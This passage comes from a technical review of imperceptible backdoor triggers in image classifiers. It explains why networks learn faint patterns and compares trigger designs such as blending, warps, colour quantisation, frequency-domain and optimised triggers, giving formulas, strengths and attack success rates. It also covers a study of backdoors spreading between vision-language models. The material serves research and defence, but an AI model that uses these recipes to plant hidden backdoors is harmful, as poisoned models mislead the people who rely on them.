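Basic SSIM ignores viewing distance and penalises small shifts that people tolerate. Wang, Zhai and Ma state that neither pixel distances nor SSIM match human vision, but they cite earlier work for this and take no measurements themselves. Veerabadran and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. They estimated how conspicuous each perturbation was with a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales, and found no sign that perturbations that were more conspicuous by this estimate influenced people more. This result concerns influence, so SSIM might still predict what people notice.

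LPIPS has a stronger claim to match human judgement because its weights were fitted to people's judgements. But ranking visible distortions by similarity is a different task from detecting faint ones, so a score that ranks well may be poor at predicting what people notice. The features that LPIPS compares can also react strongly to changes that people overlook, as the bird classifier did to noise of a single step, so LPIPS could rate an invisible change as large.

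The human tests of triggers give little evidence of how well either score works. Nguyen and Tran report PSNR and LPIPS values for warps of different strengths, but they showed people only one version of each trigger, so their results can't show how detection changes with the score. A proper test would show people warps, blended patterns and colour changes at several strengths, and check whether triggers with the same LPIPS or SSIM score are equally hard to find.

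## Why a network learns a pattern that people overlook

A change too faint for most people to notice can still give a classifier a clear signal. The usual explanation is that training uses anything that predicts the label, that a network can add up tiny changes across thousands of pixels, and that some patterns are so rare in ordinary images that even a weak copy stands out. Good evidence supports all three claims, but networks also fail to learn some faint patterns that ought to be easy.

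### Training uses whatever predicts the label

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images resembling the training images but fails when conditions change. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When position no longer matched the class, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

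Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the training labels. People would choose shape, but nothing in the images or labels marks it as the right choice. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then use how common pneumonia was there to predict whether a patient had it.

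A backdoor trigger is a shortcut that someone has planted. Unlike the positions of the stars and moons, it may appear in only 1% of the training images. The network still needs ordinary features to classify the other 99%, so its accuracy on clean images hardly drops. In the relabelled images, ordinary features point to the original class, and only the trigger consistently predicts the new label. Learning the trigger lowers the loss on all of these images at once, while without it the network would have to memorise each one. In clean-label poisoning, ordinary features already predict the label, so the network doesn't need the trigger in this way. This helps explain why stamping alone usually failed there.

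*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ. A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the label after an adversary has made the most harmful small change to each image. In this model, the training loss depends only on how useful a feature is, so the loss does not favour robust or visible features.

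A trigger detector is useful by this definition. Suppose 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images come from other classes but carry the trigger and the target label, bringing the total with that label to 5,500. Let y be +1 for the target label and −1 for the rest. A feature that responds only to the trigger then has a usefulness of about 0.18, compared with 0.63 for a perfect detector of the target label.

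Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether faint features are enough to train a classifier. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. Most of the labels now looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

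In a harder version, each image's new label depended on its old one, so every dog might be relabeled "cat". The visible features now predicted the new labels perfectly, but a network that relied on them would have called nearly every dog in the test set a cat. The new network got 43.7% of the test images right. It had learned a lot from faint features even though the visible ones were just as reliable in the training data.

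Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some of the accuracy in the random version could come from traces of visible features in the perturbations, although in the harder version such features point to the wrong answer. Later work has also corrected part of this account, because some adversarial perturbations do not exploit features that are useful on ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

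Researchers also disagree about how well people can interpret the faint features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they are entangled with robust features and may be easier to interpret than they look. These disputes mostly concern the origin of adversarial perturbations, whereas triggers require only that ordinary training can pick up features that people don't see.

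Such features can keep a network from learning the visible ones. Researchers have made "unlearnable examples" by adding noise that makes the training loss easy to reduce, and networks trained on them do very badly on ordinary test images. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reports the common explanation that the noise acts as a shortcut, supplying easily learned textures that are enough to classify the training images, so the network learns little about the objects.

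### Many small changes add up

Suppose a trigger raises or lowers each of an image's d pixel values by m, in a fixed pattern. A detector built for this pattern can multiply each value by +1 where the trigger raises it and by −1 where the trigger lowers it, then add the results. The trigger contributes m to every term, so it raises the total by md. The image's own values partly cancel. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of s, their total has a standard deviation of only s√d. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore md / (s√d) = m√d/s.

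The table below shows how the ratio depends on image size when m = 2 and s = 50. The last column gives the share of images, with or without the trigger, that the detector gets wrong if the totals follow a bell curve and its threshold is halfway between the two average totals.

| What the detector uses | d | Signal-to-noise ratio | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value | 1 | 0.04 | 49% |
| A 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | 2.2 | 13% |
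| A 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 15.5 | Practically none |

A single pixel value gives almost no evidence that the pattern is present, but 150,528 of them together are enough to detect it. The detector reverses the signs of the decreases and then adds up all the values. People can't do this sum by looking, because the eye blurs neighbouring points together, so nearby increases and decreases tend to cancel. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss useful features of this kind because their eyes are not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in a fine pattern spread over the whole image.

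Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used similar reasoning in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* to work out how strong a random plus-and-minus trigger must be. For a detector to recognise the trigger 99.9% of the time, the calculated minimum change is 2.94 steps on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 steps on Belgian traffic signs resized to 224 by 224 pixels.

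The experiments used changes of 4 steps on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the traffic signs. Across five random patterns per dataset, the attack success rate on an 18-layer residual network was 95.3% to 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% to 98.7% on the traffic signs. Networks can clearly learn such patterns, but the results hardly test the formula for the minimum change. The success rates were below 99.9% even though the changes exceeded the calculated minimum, by a factor of 25 on the traffic signs. The minimum there was 0.12 steps, which is too small a change for an image stored in whole numbers to hold.

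The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because the detector is given the pattern in advance, while a network has to learn it during training. It also treats pixel values as independent, but neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, which can make a trigger much harder or much easier to detect.

### Directions in which images hardly vary

Two neighbouring pixel values might each have a standard deviation of 50, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. When one is bright, the other usually is too, so their sum varies widely and their difference varies little. Raising both by 2 steps moves the pair 2√2, or about 2.8 steps, in a direction where the standard deviation is about 70, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.04. Raising one by 2 and lowering the other by 2 moves the pair just as far, but the standard deviation in that direction is only 11, so the ratio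 is 0.25.

The two changes have the same PSNR, but the opposing change stands out six times as clearly. If a 32 by 32 colour image consisted of 1,536 such pairs, uncorrelated with one another, the ratio would be 9.9 for opposing changes throughout the image and 1.6 for matching changes. The calculation for independent pixels gave 2.2 for both.

The difference between the two pixels is a low-variance direction, a combination of pixel values that hardly varies across ordinary images. For a whole image with pixel covariance matrix Σ, the best weighted sum of pixel values detects a trigger η with a squared signal-to-noise ratio of ηᵀΣ⁻¹η. This is the sum, over uncorrelated directions, of the trigger's squared component in each direction divided by the variance in that direction. A small component can therefore add a lot to the ratio if the variance in its direction is small enough.

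Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain non-robust features. In their simplified model, each class forms a Gaussian cloud, and a change along a low-variance direction covers a large distance in the measure relevant to the classifier, even if it barely alters the pixels. They prove that, for a given total variance, this classifier is least vulnerable to small perturbations when the variance is equal in all directions. In photographs, the variance differs greatly between directions.

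### How small a trigger can be

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of triggers based on this separation from ordinary data. It considers images of two classes, 0 and 1. The attacker selects each training image for poisoning with the same probability ρ, adds the same trigger η to every selected image and relabels it 0. The learner then estimates the probability that any given image has label 1.

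They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's average error on clean images and on triggered images stays within a constant multiple of a clean model's error on clean images. This is a looser standard than a high ASR, because a poisoned model with ten times the error of a clean one still qualifies if the ratio does not keep growing.

Their upper bounds on the error depend on how many ordinary images differ from their class average by at least a quarter of the trigger's length, measured in the trigger's direction. If few do, triggered images rarely resemble ordinary ones, and the model can give each group its own answer. The bounds also depend on the poisoning rate ρ, the share of training images that carry the trigger. One term in the bound for clean images contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ), and the matching term for triggered images contains 1/ρ. At a poisoning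 rate of 1%, these factors are 1.01 and 100, so the guarantee for triggered images is much weaker when few training images carry the trigger.

For Gaussian classes, the best direction for a trigger of a given length is provably the one with the lowest variance. In that direction, an attack succeeds if the trigger's squared length is at least c₂ ln n and fails if it is at most c₁ ln n, where n is the number of training images and c₁ and c₂ are constants. A clean model improves with more data, so a successful attack then needs less overlap between triggered and ordinary images. The required length grows only as √(ln n), so going from 50,000 images to 5 million raises it by about 19%.

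In the proof, both constants are proportional to the variance in the chosen direction, so halving the standard deviation in that direction halves the required length. But c₂ is at least 16 times c₁, so the theorem gives no result for a range of lengths whose upper end is at least four times its lower end.

If ordinary images do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction works at any size, because there is no ordinary variation to hide it. For example, black-and-white photographs stored as colour images have equal red, green and blue values at every pixel. Raising all the red values by one step produces a combination that no ordinary image contains. By checking whether red exceeds green, a model can then recognise every triggered image without mistaking any ordinary image for one. Similarly, the corner of the MNIST digits where Gu and colleagues placed their trigger was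 dark in every ordinary image.

Wang, Xian and colleagues argue that this explains why imperceptible triggers work, because photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. Almost any random array of pixel values looks like static. But photographs could occupy a small part of the space and still vary in every direction, if they lie on a thin curved surface. The surface of a ball, for example, has no thickness but extends in all three dimensions.

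Camera noise also gives every direction some variance, and rounding pixel values to whole numbers alone adds a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps. For real photographs, a direction with very little variance is therefore a better model than one with none. The trigger has to be small, but rounding also sets a practical minimum, because a change of less than half a step disappears when a program rounds the altered image.

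The experiments only partly support the theory. In a two-dimensional simulation with 100 training points, error on triggered data was lowest when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the class averages. The data varied least in that direction, as the theory predicts, but a trigger in that direction also moves points neither towards nor away from the other class, so the result could be due to either property. A simulation in which the data varied least along the line between the class averages would have shown which one mattered.

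Wang, Xian and colleagues also tested corner patches of increasing brightness. On MNIST, a patch with a pixel value of 3 gave 91% accuracy on triggered images and 89% on clean ones, while a value of 30 gave 99% on both. The brighter trigger worked better, in line with the general bounds. But if ordinary digits leave that corner dark, the theorem for empty directions suggests that brightness should make little difference. The results don't contradict the theorem, which ignores constant factors and describes ever larger training sets, but they show that "any size" is a poor guide to how a real network behaves when trained on a limited dataset.

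A third test, on CIFAR-10, measured how much each trigger changed every dimension, divided by the standard deviation in that dimension. The warp and two triggers that differ between training and test images made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions. Dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the result, so this is weak evidence that low variance makes triggers effective. The theory also doesn't cover warps, because it assumes a constant η and a warp changes each image differently.

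The theorems also assume that the poisoning rate stays fixed as the dataset grows, so they do not cover an attacker who adds only a few dozen images however large the dataset becomes. They further assume that the learner's error falls as fast on poisoned data as a clean model's error does on clean data. Wang, Xian and colleagues consider this second assumption almost certain to hold, but it is doubtful for convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers, which slide small filters across the picture.

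### Fine detail and the limits of sight

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel usually lie in low-variance directions. Broad changes from light to dark are much more common. Across many photographs, variance at a given spatial frequency falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so stripes ten times as fine have about a hundredth of the variance. The eye's contrast sensitivity also drops steeply for fine patterns. Fine stripes or noise can therefore stand out to a detector even though people see them poorly.

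Differences between colour channels work similarly. Red, green and blue values usually rise and fall together in photographs, so a pattern that changes them in opposite directions resembles little of the ordinary variation in an image. People also see fine colour patterns poorly.

The patterns that vary little across photographs are only partly the same as those that people see poorly. How well people see a pattern depends on how large the picture appears, while the network receives the same pixel values regardless. People are also fairly insensitive to very broad gradients, but these vary so much across photographs that a faint one gives a network little usable signal. The texture of a gravel beach hides a trigger from people, but it also adds variation that the network must separate from the trigger.

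Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for direct evidence that networks use fine detail. They used the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different frequencies, to split each image into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. They show eight CIFAR-10 test images for which an 18-layer residual network classified both the original and the high-frequency part correctly, although people can barely make out the high-frequency part. The network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person.

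The eight selected images show that this can happen, but not how often. To find out what a network learns from each part of an image, Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained networks on only the low-frequency part or only the high-frequency part, then tested them on ordinary images. The cutoff between the two parts is the highest frequency that counts as low.

| Cutoff | Test accuracy after training on low frequencies | Test accuracy after training on high frequencies |
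|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks trained on high frequencies fitted at least 93.8% of their training images, but on the test set they mostly did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Low frequencies evidently carry far more of the information a network needs to classify ordinary images. But the comparison may understate the value of fine detail, because the test images contained low frequencies that were absent from these networks' training images.

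In another test, they smoothed the first layer's filters in an ordinarily trained network to make the network less sensitive to fine detail. At the strongest setting, accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under a strong adversarial attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%. This suggests that the network's reliance on fine detail contributed to both its accuracy and its vulnerability. But they did not retrain the network after changing the filters, so part of the drop in clean accuracy could come from damage caused by the change rather than from the loss of fine detail.

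Networks also tend to learn coarse patterns first. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a network with correct labels, and after one pass through the data it classified around 40% of the heavily blurred training images correctly. When they shuffled the labels, the network barely learned the blurred images. They suggest that training starts with low frequencies because these predict correct labels best and so reduce the loss fastest.

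*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) describes this order of learning as a general tendency and distinguishes two meanings of frequency. Input frequency is how quickly pixel values change across an image, and response frequency is how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes. A fine pattern has a high input frequency, while a faint trigger of any shape requires a high response frequency because a small change to the image has to change the output. Both tendencies should delay the learning of a faint trigger but need not prevent it. The coarse content of a relabelled image predicts a class other than its new label, so the trigger can still reduce the loss after the network has learned the ordinary images.

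### A pattern that one network learns may fail on another

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) gave convolutional networks a task that should have been trivial. Each 32 by 32 greyscale image was random noise with a faint wave pattern added for one class and subtracted for the other. The noise had no component in the direction of the pattern, so a single weighted sum of the pixels could separate the classes perfectly. The researchers repeated the task with many different wave patterns, using 10,000 training images for each.

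Most of the networks fitted nearly all of the training images, but on new images they did well with some wave patterns and badly with others. The large network DenseNet succeeded with only a few. Logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum, did better. The networks could have represented the same sum, but they fitted the noise in the training images instead. The theorem of Wang, Xian and colleagues allows a trigger of any size in an empty direction like this one, but only if the learner can generalize from the poisoned data, and here common networks could not.

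Much of the problem came from pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values to make the internal image smaller. If a layer averages pairs of columns, for instance, stripes of +4 and −4 become zero, and later layers cannot use them. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, the networks did about equally well with all the wave patterns.

An architecture's neural anisotropy directions are a list of directions in image space, ranked by how readily the network uses them to separate classes. Researchers estimated the list for each architecture from untrained networks by measuring which changes to the input affected the output most. The lists differed between architectures and did not simply run from coarse patterns to fine ones. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) confirms that such a list can rank linearly separable tasks by how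 hard they are for a convolutional network to learn, though the theory behind it is only an approximation.

The ranking also mattered for photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training image, coded so that it predicted the class perfectly, and tested an 18-layer residual network on images without the pattern. When the pattern lay in one of the network's preferred directions, test accuracy was very low because the network had relied on it and used few of the real features. When an equally strong pattern lay in one of the least preferred directions, the network made little use of it and classified the test images almost as well as usual.

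This qualifies the claim that training uses any predictive feature. The training loss may not distinguish between features, but the architecture affects which ones the network learns. The experiment differs from a typical backdoor because every image carried a pattern and its visible content still predicted the label. A network might learn the same unfavourable pattern when relabelled images offer no easier clue. But the pattern was also the only clue in the noise task, and the networks still failed to learn many of the patterns, so this is uncertain.

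Architecture affects coarse shortcuts as well. The network that learned the positions of the stars and moons was fully connected, with a separate weight for each pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this shortcut, because such a network applies the same filters everywhere. A corner patch can still trigger a convolutional network, which can recognise the patch by its appearance.

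Different architectures share many faint features. Ilyas and colleagues used a 50-layer residual network to make the perturbations for the harder version of their apparently mislabelled dataset, then trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial perturbations made for the residual network. A trigger built on features that one network uses may therefore work on another, but less reliably, and its attack success rate on the first network is not enough to predict the drop.

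## How subtle patterns are designed

The designer of a faint trigger can choose the pattern in advance or use an optimiser to find it. Patterns chosen in advance usually exploit something that people see poorly, such as fine colour detail, slight shifts in position or noise in an area that is already busy. Optimised patterns depend more on keeping the change small by some measure. The designs also differ in how much of the training process the attacker must control, so two attacks with 99% success rates may not be comparable.

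### Patterns added to every image

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced blending, which mixes a pattern p into an image x with the formula T(x) = (1 − α)x + αp. This is the same as x + α(p − x), so the size of the change depends on the image. With α = 0.1 and a pattern value of 200, a pixel value of 100 rises by 10, one of 190 rises by 1 and one of 250 falls by 5. The trigger is faintest where the picture already resembles the pattern. Blending at this α also lowers the picture's contrast by a tenth, which few people would notice without the original. But recognisable shapes in the pattern show through, and Nguyen and Tran's participants spotted nearly all the blended images.

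Blending a pattern into training images has some effect even when the images keep their correct labels. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an attack success rate of 53.4% on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the training images contained the pattern.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) also left the labels correct, but added faint vertical stripes. Every pixel value in column j changes by Δ sin(2πfj/w), where Δ is the strength, f is the number of light-dark cycles across the image and w is the image width. With Δ = 4 and four cycles across a 32-pixel image, the changes in successive columns are 0, 2.8, 4, 2.8, 0, −2.8, −4 and −2.8, repeating across the image. The PSNR is about 39 decibels before rounding. The stripes in Nguyen and Tran's test were not well hidden. The designer can set f to make the stripes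 too fine to see at the expected viewing size, although a network's pooling layers may average the finest ones away.

The dispersed pattern of Wang, Zhao and colleagues uses random signs instead of a wave. Its formula is T(x) = x + mP, where P consists of +1s and −1s and m is the strength in steps. With m = 4, a pixel value of 100 becomes 104 or 96. Each sign covers a block of neighbouring pixels (4 by 4 on CIFAR-10), and the right half of the pattern mirrors the left. This helps the pattern survive blurring and flipping. By the paper's formula, the CIFAR-10 trigger contains only about 73 independent signs, so it is much coarser than camera noise.

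Spreading the trigger over the image did not clearly beat fading a patch. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network of the same design had an accuracy of 89.5%:

| Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 99.9% | 82.8% | 0.896 | 0.0716 |
| Patch, 90% transparent | 95.7% | 86.7% | 0.992 | 0.0008 |
| Dispersed pattern, 4 steps | 95.3% | 87.1% | 0.979 | 0.0031 |
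| Dispersed pattern, 6 steps | 96.5% | 88.2% | 0.968 | 0.0044 |

The nearly transparent patch had about the same ASR as the 4-step pattern and was the smaller change on both image scores. But both scores average over the whole picture, which favours a change confined to one corner. The dispersed pattern benefits more from large images, because a detector can add up more pixels. On a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a traffic sign, LPIPS was 0.009 for a 3-step dispersed pattern and 0.046 for a patch with 70% transparency.

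### Changes that depend on the image

WaNet, Nguyen and Tran's design, moves pixels instead of adding anything to them. The new value at position (i, j) is the old value at (i + u, j + v), where u and v are small displacements that vary smoothly across the picture. Nguyen and Tran draw random displacements on a coarse grid and interpolate between the grid points. If part of the image shifts by half a pixel, a pixel at a sharp edge between values of 100 and 200 becomes 150. Pixels in a gentle gradient that rises by 2 steps per pixel change by 1 step, and a flat area doesn't change. The changes are therefore largest where the picture already has edges and texture, which helps to hide them.

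In *LIRA* (2021), Doan, Lao and colleagues trained WaNet models to compare with their own design. The warp had an ASR of 99% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 94%, and 98% on German traffic signs, with a clean accuracy of 99%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the network classified only 57% of the clean images correctly but the ASR was still 99%, so a network can evidently learn to recognise a warp more reliably than the objects in the pictures.

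BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, divides the range from 0 to 255 into n equal intervals and moves each pixel value to the nearest boundary:

T(x) = (255/n) · round(nx/255)

The original design uses n = 31, which gives 32 levels about 8.2 steps apart. A pixel value of 100 becomes 98.7, and 104 becomes 106.9. Rounding alone would slightly darken a flat grey area of value 100 and turn smooth gradients into visible bands. Dithering prevents both. In the grey area, it sets about 16% of the pixels to 106.9 and the rest to 98.7, so the average stays at 100. From a normal distance, the eye averages neighbouring pixels and sees nearly the original shade, while the network receives an image with an unusual set of values.

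BppAttack uses label changes and a special training procedure to make the network learn such a weak signal. When Wu, Sun and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 2.5% of the training images poisoned, they measured an attack success rate of 12.5%. With correct labels and ordinary training, it was 8.2%. These low figures come from a team promoting its own improved version of the attack, and they depend on how faithfully the team reproduced the training procedure. Still, they suggest that a network may fail to learn this trigger without the label changes and special training.

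*An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2022) introduced FTrojan, which changes an image's frequency coefficients. A discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, describes a block of pixels as a sum of waves, and each coefficient gives the strength of one wave. FTrojan adds a constant to a few chosen coefficients and converts the result back into pixels. It changes only the two channels that carry colour differences, and not the brightness channel, because people see fine colour detail poorly.

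FTrojan computes T(x) = D⁻¹(D(x) + δe), where D is the transform, e marks the chosen coefficient and δ is the amount added. Since D is linear, this simplifies to x + δD⁻¹(e), so FTrojan adds the same faint wave to every image, apart from rounding and clipping. This makes it more like the stripes than a warp, though its waves are in colour. When 24 is added to one coefficient of an 8 by 8 block, the root-mean-square change to the 64 values is 3 steps, and no value changes by more than 6.

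Li, Li and colleagues built ISSBA, an image-specific design that uses an encoder borrowed from steganography, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2021). The trigger is T(x) = E(x, s), where E is the encoder, x is the image and s is a fixed string. Training teaches the encoder to keep the image close to the original while making the string recoverable by a decoder. The pixel changes therefore depend on each image's content and are never quite the same for two images.

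*Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, Qian and Zhang, 2022) measured how much ISSBA alters an image. On German traffic signs resized to 128 by 128 pixels, ISSBA left only 9% of pixel values unchanged and moved 39% of them by at least 5 steps. The average change was almost 5 steps, so the PSNR cannot exceed about 34 decibels. The total change, measured by L1, is 25 times that of a plainly visible 6 by 6 coloured square. ISSBA's changes are hard to see because of how they are arranged, but they are large by any measure that adds up pixel differences. The ASR was 99.98% on the traffic signs and 99.88% on photographs of celebrities' faces, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

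### Designs based on models of human sight

Some recent designers start from an explicit model of what people can see and adapt an existing trigger to it. Wu, Sun and colleagues use the eye's unequal sensitivity to colours. For blending, they change the weight α from 0.2 in every channel to 0.2 in red, 0.1 in green and 0.3 in blue. If the pattern is 100 steps brighter than the picture in all three channels, the changes go from 20 steps in each channel to 20 in red, 10 in green and 30 in blue. With standard video weights, the rise in brightness falls from 20 steps to about 15. The mean squared error grows from 400 to 467, so the new version is a larger change by PSNR even though it alters brightness less.

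The new weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) of clean-label blending from 53.4% to 60.5% when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, and from 52.0% to 74.8% when 2.5% was poisoned. These gains are hard to interpret because the paper's results vary widely between experiments that seem similar. For example, a corner patch on 1% of the images, chosen at random and correctly labelled, has an ASR of 37.2% in one comparison and 20.5% in another.

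They also adapted BppAttack by rounding blue values to levels about 32 steps apart and leaving red and green unchanged. Before dithering, this can move a blue value by up to 16 steps, but it changes the brightness by less than 2. The original BppAttack can move each channel by about 4 steps, which changes the brightness by about 4 if all three move in the same direction.

The network learned the blue version less well than the green or red versions. With 2.5% of the images poisoned and correctly labelled, coarse rounding had an ASR of 68.6% in the blue channel, 72.2% in green and 84.1% in red. With slightly finer rounding, the ASR was 60.0% in blue, 73.8% in green and 67.6% in red. If this holds more generally, putting the trigger in the blue channel, where people see least, makes it harder to notice but less reliable.

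The colour model may make the trigger harder to see, but much of the attack's success came from the choice of images to poison. Wu, Sun and colleagues first train a network and note which images it repeatedly "forgets", meaning that it classifies them correctly and then gets them wrong again. Poisoning these images pushes the network to rely on the trigger, as with the images that Turner and colleagues made harder to recognise. With 1% of the images poisoned, the network hardly learned the blue version of the trigger when those images were chosen at random (an ASR of 1.4%). The ASR rose to 74.4% with the most often forgotten images and to 82.5% after a further refinement of the choice.

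Some pictures also hide a given trigger better than others. A black patch is hard to see in a dark corner, and a faint texture is hard to see in foliage. The team compares each picture with its triggered copy and keeps the pictures that change least, measuring the change by squared pixel differences for patches and by a score based on edges for patterns that cover the whole image. Combined with the other two methods, this selection lowered the ASR from 86.2% to 77.7% for the patch and from 84.1% to 77.5% for blending, again with 1% of the images poisoned. When it was used alone, however, the ASR rose. With 1% of the images poisoned, it went from 20.5% to 21.3% for the patch and from 53.4% to 57.9% for blending. With 2.5%, it went from 34.1% to 70.4% for the patch and from 52.0% to 74.1% for blending. Hiding a trigger in a similar picture therefore does not necessarily make it harder to learn.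 Wu, Sun and colleagues suggest that the similarity reduces the competition between the trigger and the ordinary features of the target class.

*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the trigger to each picture instead of selecting pictures that suit it. The method first sets the trigger's base colour to B = (1 − λ)G + λR, where G is a fixed grey, R is the average colour of the area the trigger will cover and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If G is 128, R is 200 and λ is 0.75, the base colour is 182. This is 18 steps from the area's average colour, whereas the plain grey would be 72 steps away.

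They then add a fixed texture whose strength depends on how busy the picture is. They measure busyness as the average brightness difference between neighbouring pixels, adding the horizontal and vertical differences together. A clear sky in which neighbours differ by 1 step in each direction scores 2, and a gravel beach in which they differ by 30 scores 60. Pictures that score below a threshold get a weak texture with softened borders, while those above it get a stronger texture, concentrated where the local differences are greatest. This formula accounts for texture masking, which the visibility threshold in *GreedyFool* does not.

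Fu and colleagues tested the trigger on models that answer questions about pictures, not on image classifiers. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer, and the researchers studied whether a second model would acquire it by learning from the first. When its training data included enough triggered pictures, the second model refused on more than 97% of triggered pictures in five of the six model pairings. This is good evidence that a model can learn a trigger whose colour and strength change from picture to picture. The experiment did not measure how much adapting the trigger to each picture helps hide it from people.

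### Letting an optimiser choose

An optimiser can search for a pattern that the network learns easily. It usually looks for the trigger T that minimises L(f(T(x)), t) + λ · size(T(x) − x). The classification loss L is low when the model f assigns the triggered image T(x) to the target class t. The second term penalises large changes to the original image x, and the weight λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the loss. Alternatively, the designer can replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the size of the change.

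How the size of a change is measured determines what the pattern looks like. Suppose the model's score for the target class rises by 3 for each step added to one pixel value and by 1 for each step added to either of two others. Under an L-infinity limit of 2, no value may change by more than 2 steps, so the best choice is to raise all three by 2, which adds 10 to the score. Under an L2 limit of about 3.3, the best choice is to raise them by 3, 1 and 1, which adds 11. Under an L0 limit of 1, only one value may change, so the best choice is to raise the first as far as possible. An L-infinity limit therefore tends to produce faint noise everywhere, an L2 penalty concentrates the change where it has most effect, and an L0 penalty leaves a few isolated dots that may be bright.

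*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) adapts an older attack that finds a pattern that strongly activates certain units in a trained network, then retrains the network to connect those units with the target class. The older attack produced conspicuous patches. Adding an L2 penalty on the size of the changes produces a faint pattern, while an L0 penalty on the number of changed values produces a sparse one. The L0 version is harder to compute because the number of changed values does not fall gradually as the changes shrink, so the optimiser has no gradient to show which value to restore.

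Trigger design can be formulated as an optimisation problem with two levels. At the inner level, the attacker retrains a network on a mix of clean and triggered images. At the outer level, the attacker scores the retrained network on held-out images by adding its loss on clean images to its loss on triggered ones. In principle, evaluating each candidate trigger therefore requires retraining the network. Choosing a trigger that maximises the response of units in an existing network avoids this repeated retraining, but it optimises a substitute for the combined loss.

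The same paper describes a design that uses no optimisation. It writes a text into the last binary digit of the pixel values, so that 138 becomes 139 if the next bit of the text is 1 and stays at 138 if the bit is 0. No value changes by more than 1 and about half do not change, which gives a PSNR of about 51 decibels if the text fills the image. Li and colleagues describe their designs as fairly effective on four datasets. Doan and colleagues are more critical, citing success rates below 75% for one MNIST digit and below 70% for another.

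Doan and colleagues deal with the two levels by training the trigger and the classifier together. Their trigger is T(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small neural network that computes faint noise for each image, and no value of g(x) may exceed a limit ε. The classifier minimises the average of two losses, one on clean images with their true labels and one on triggered images with the target label, while g minimises only the second.

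If both networks changed at every step, one could improve faster than the other and stall the training. The team therefore trains the classifier for a while against a fixed version of g, then updates g, and repeats this many times so that the classifier and the trigger adapt to each other. It then freezes g and trains only the classifier until its accuracy on clean images recovers.

The design, called LIRA, had an ASR that rounded to 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, with no visible loss of clean accuracy. In a harder task, the network had to label each triggered image as the class after its true one, so it still had to recognise the object. The ASR was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on Tiny ImageNet, about the same as the clean accuracy on each. The ASR can hardly exceed the clean accuracy in this task, because the network cannot reliably choose the next class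 if it gets the true one wrong.

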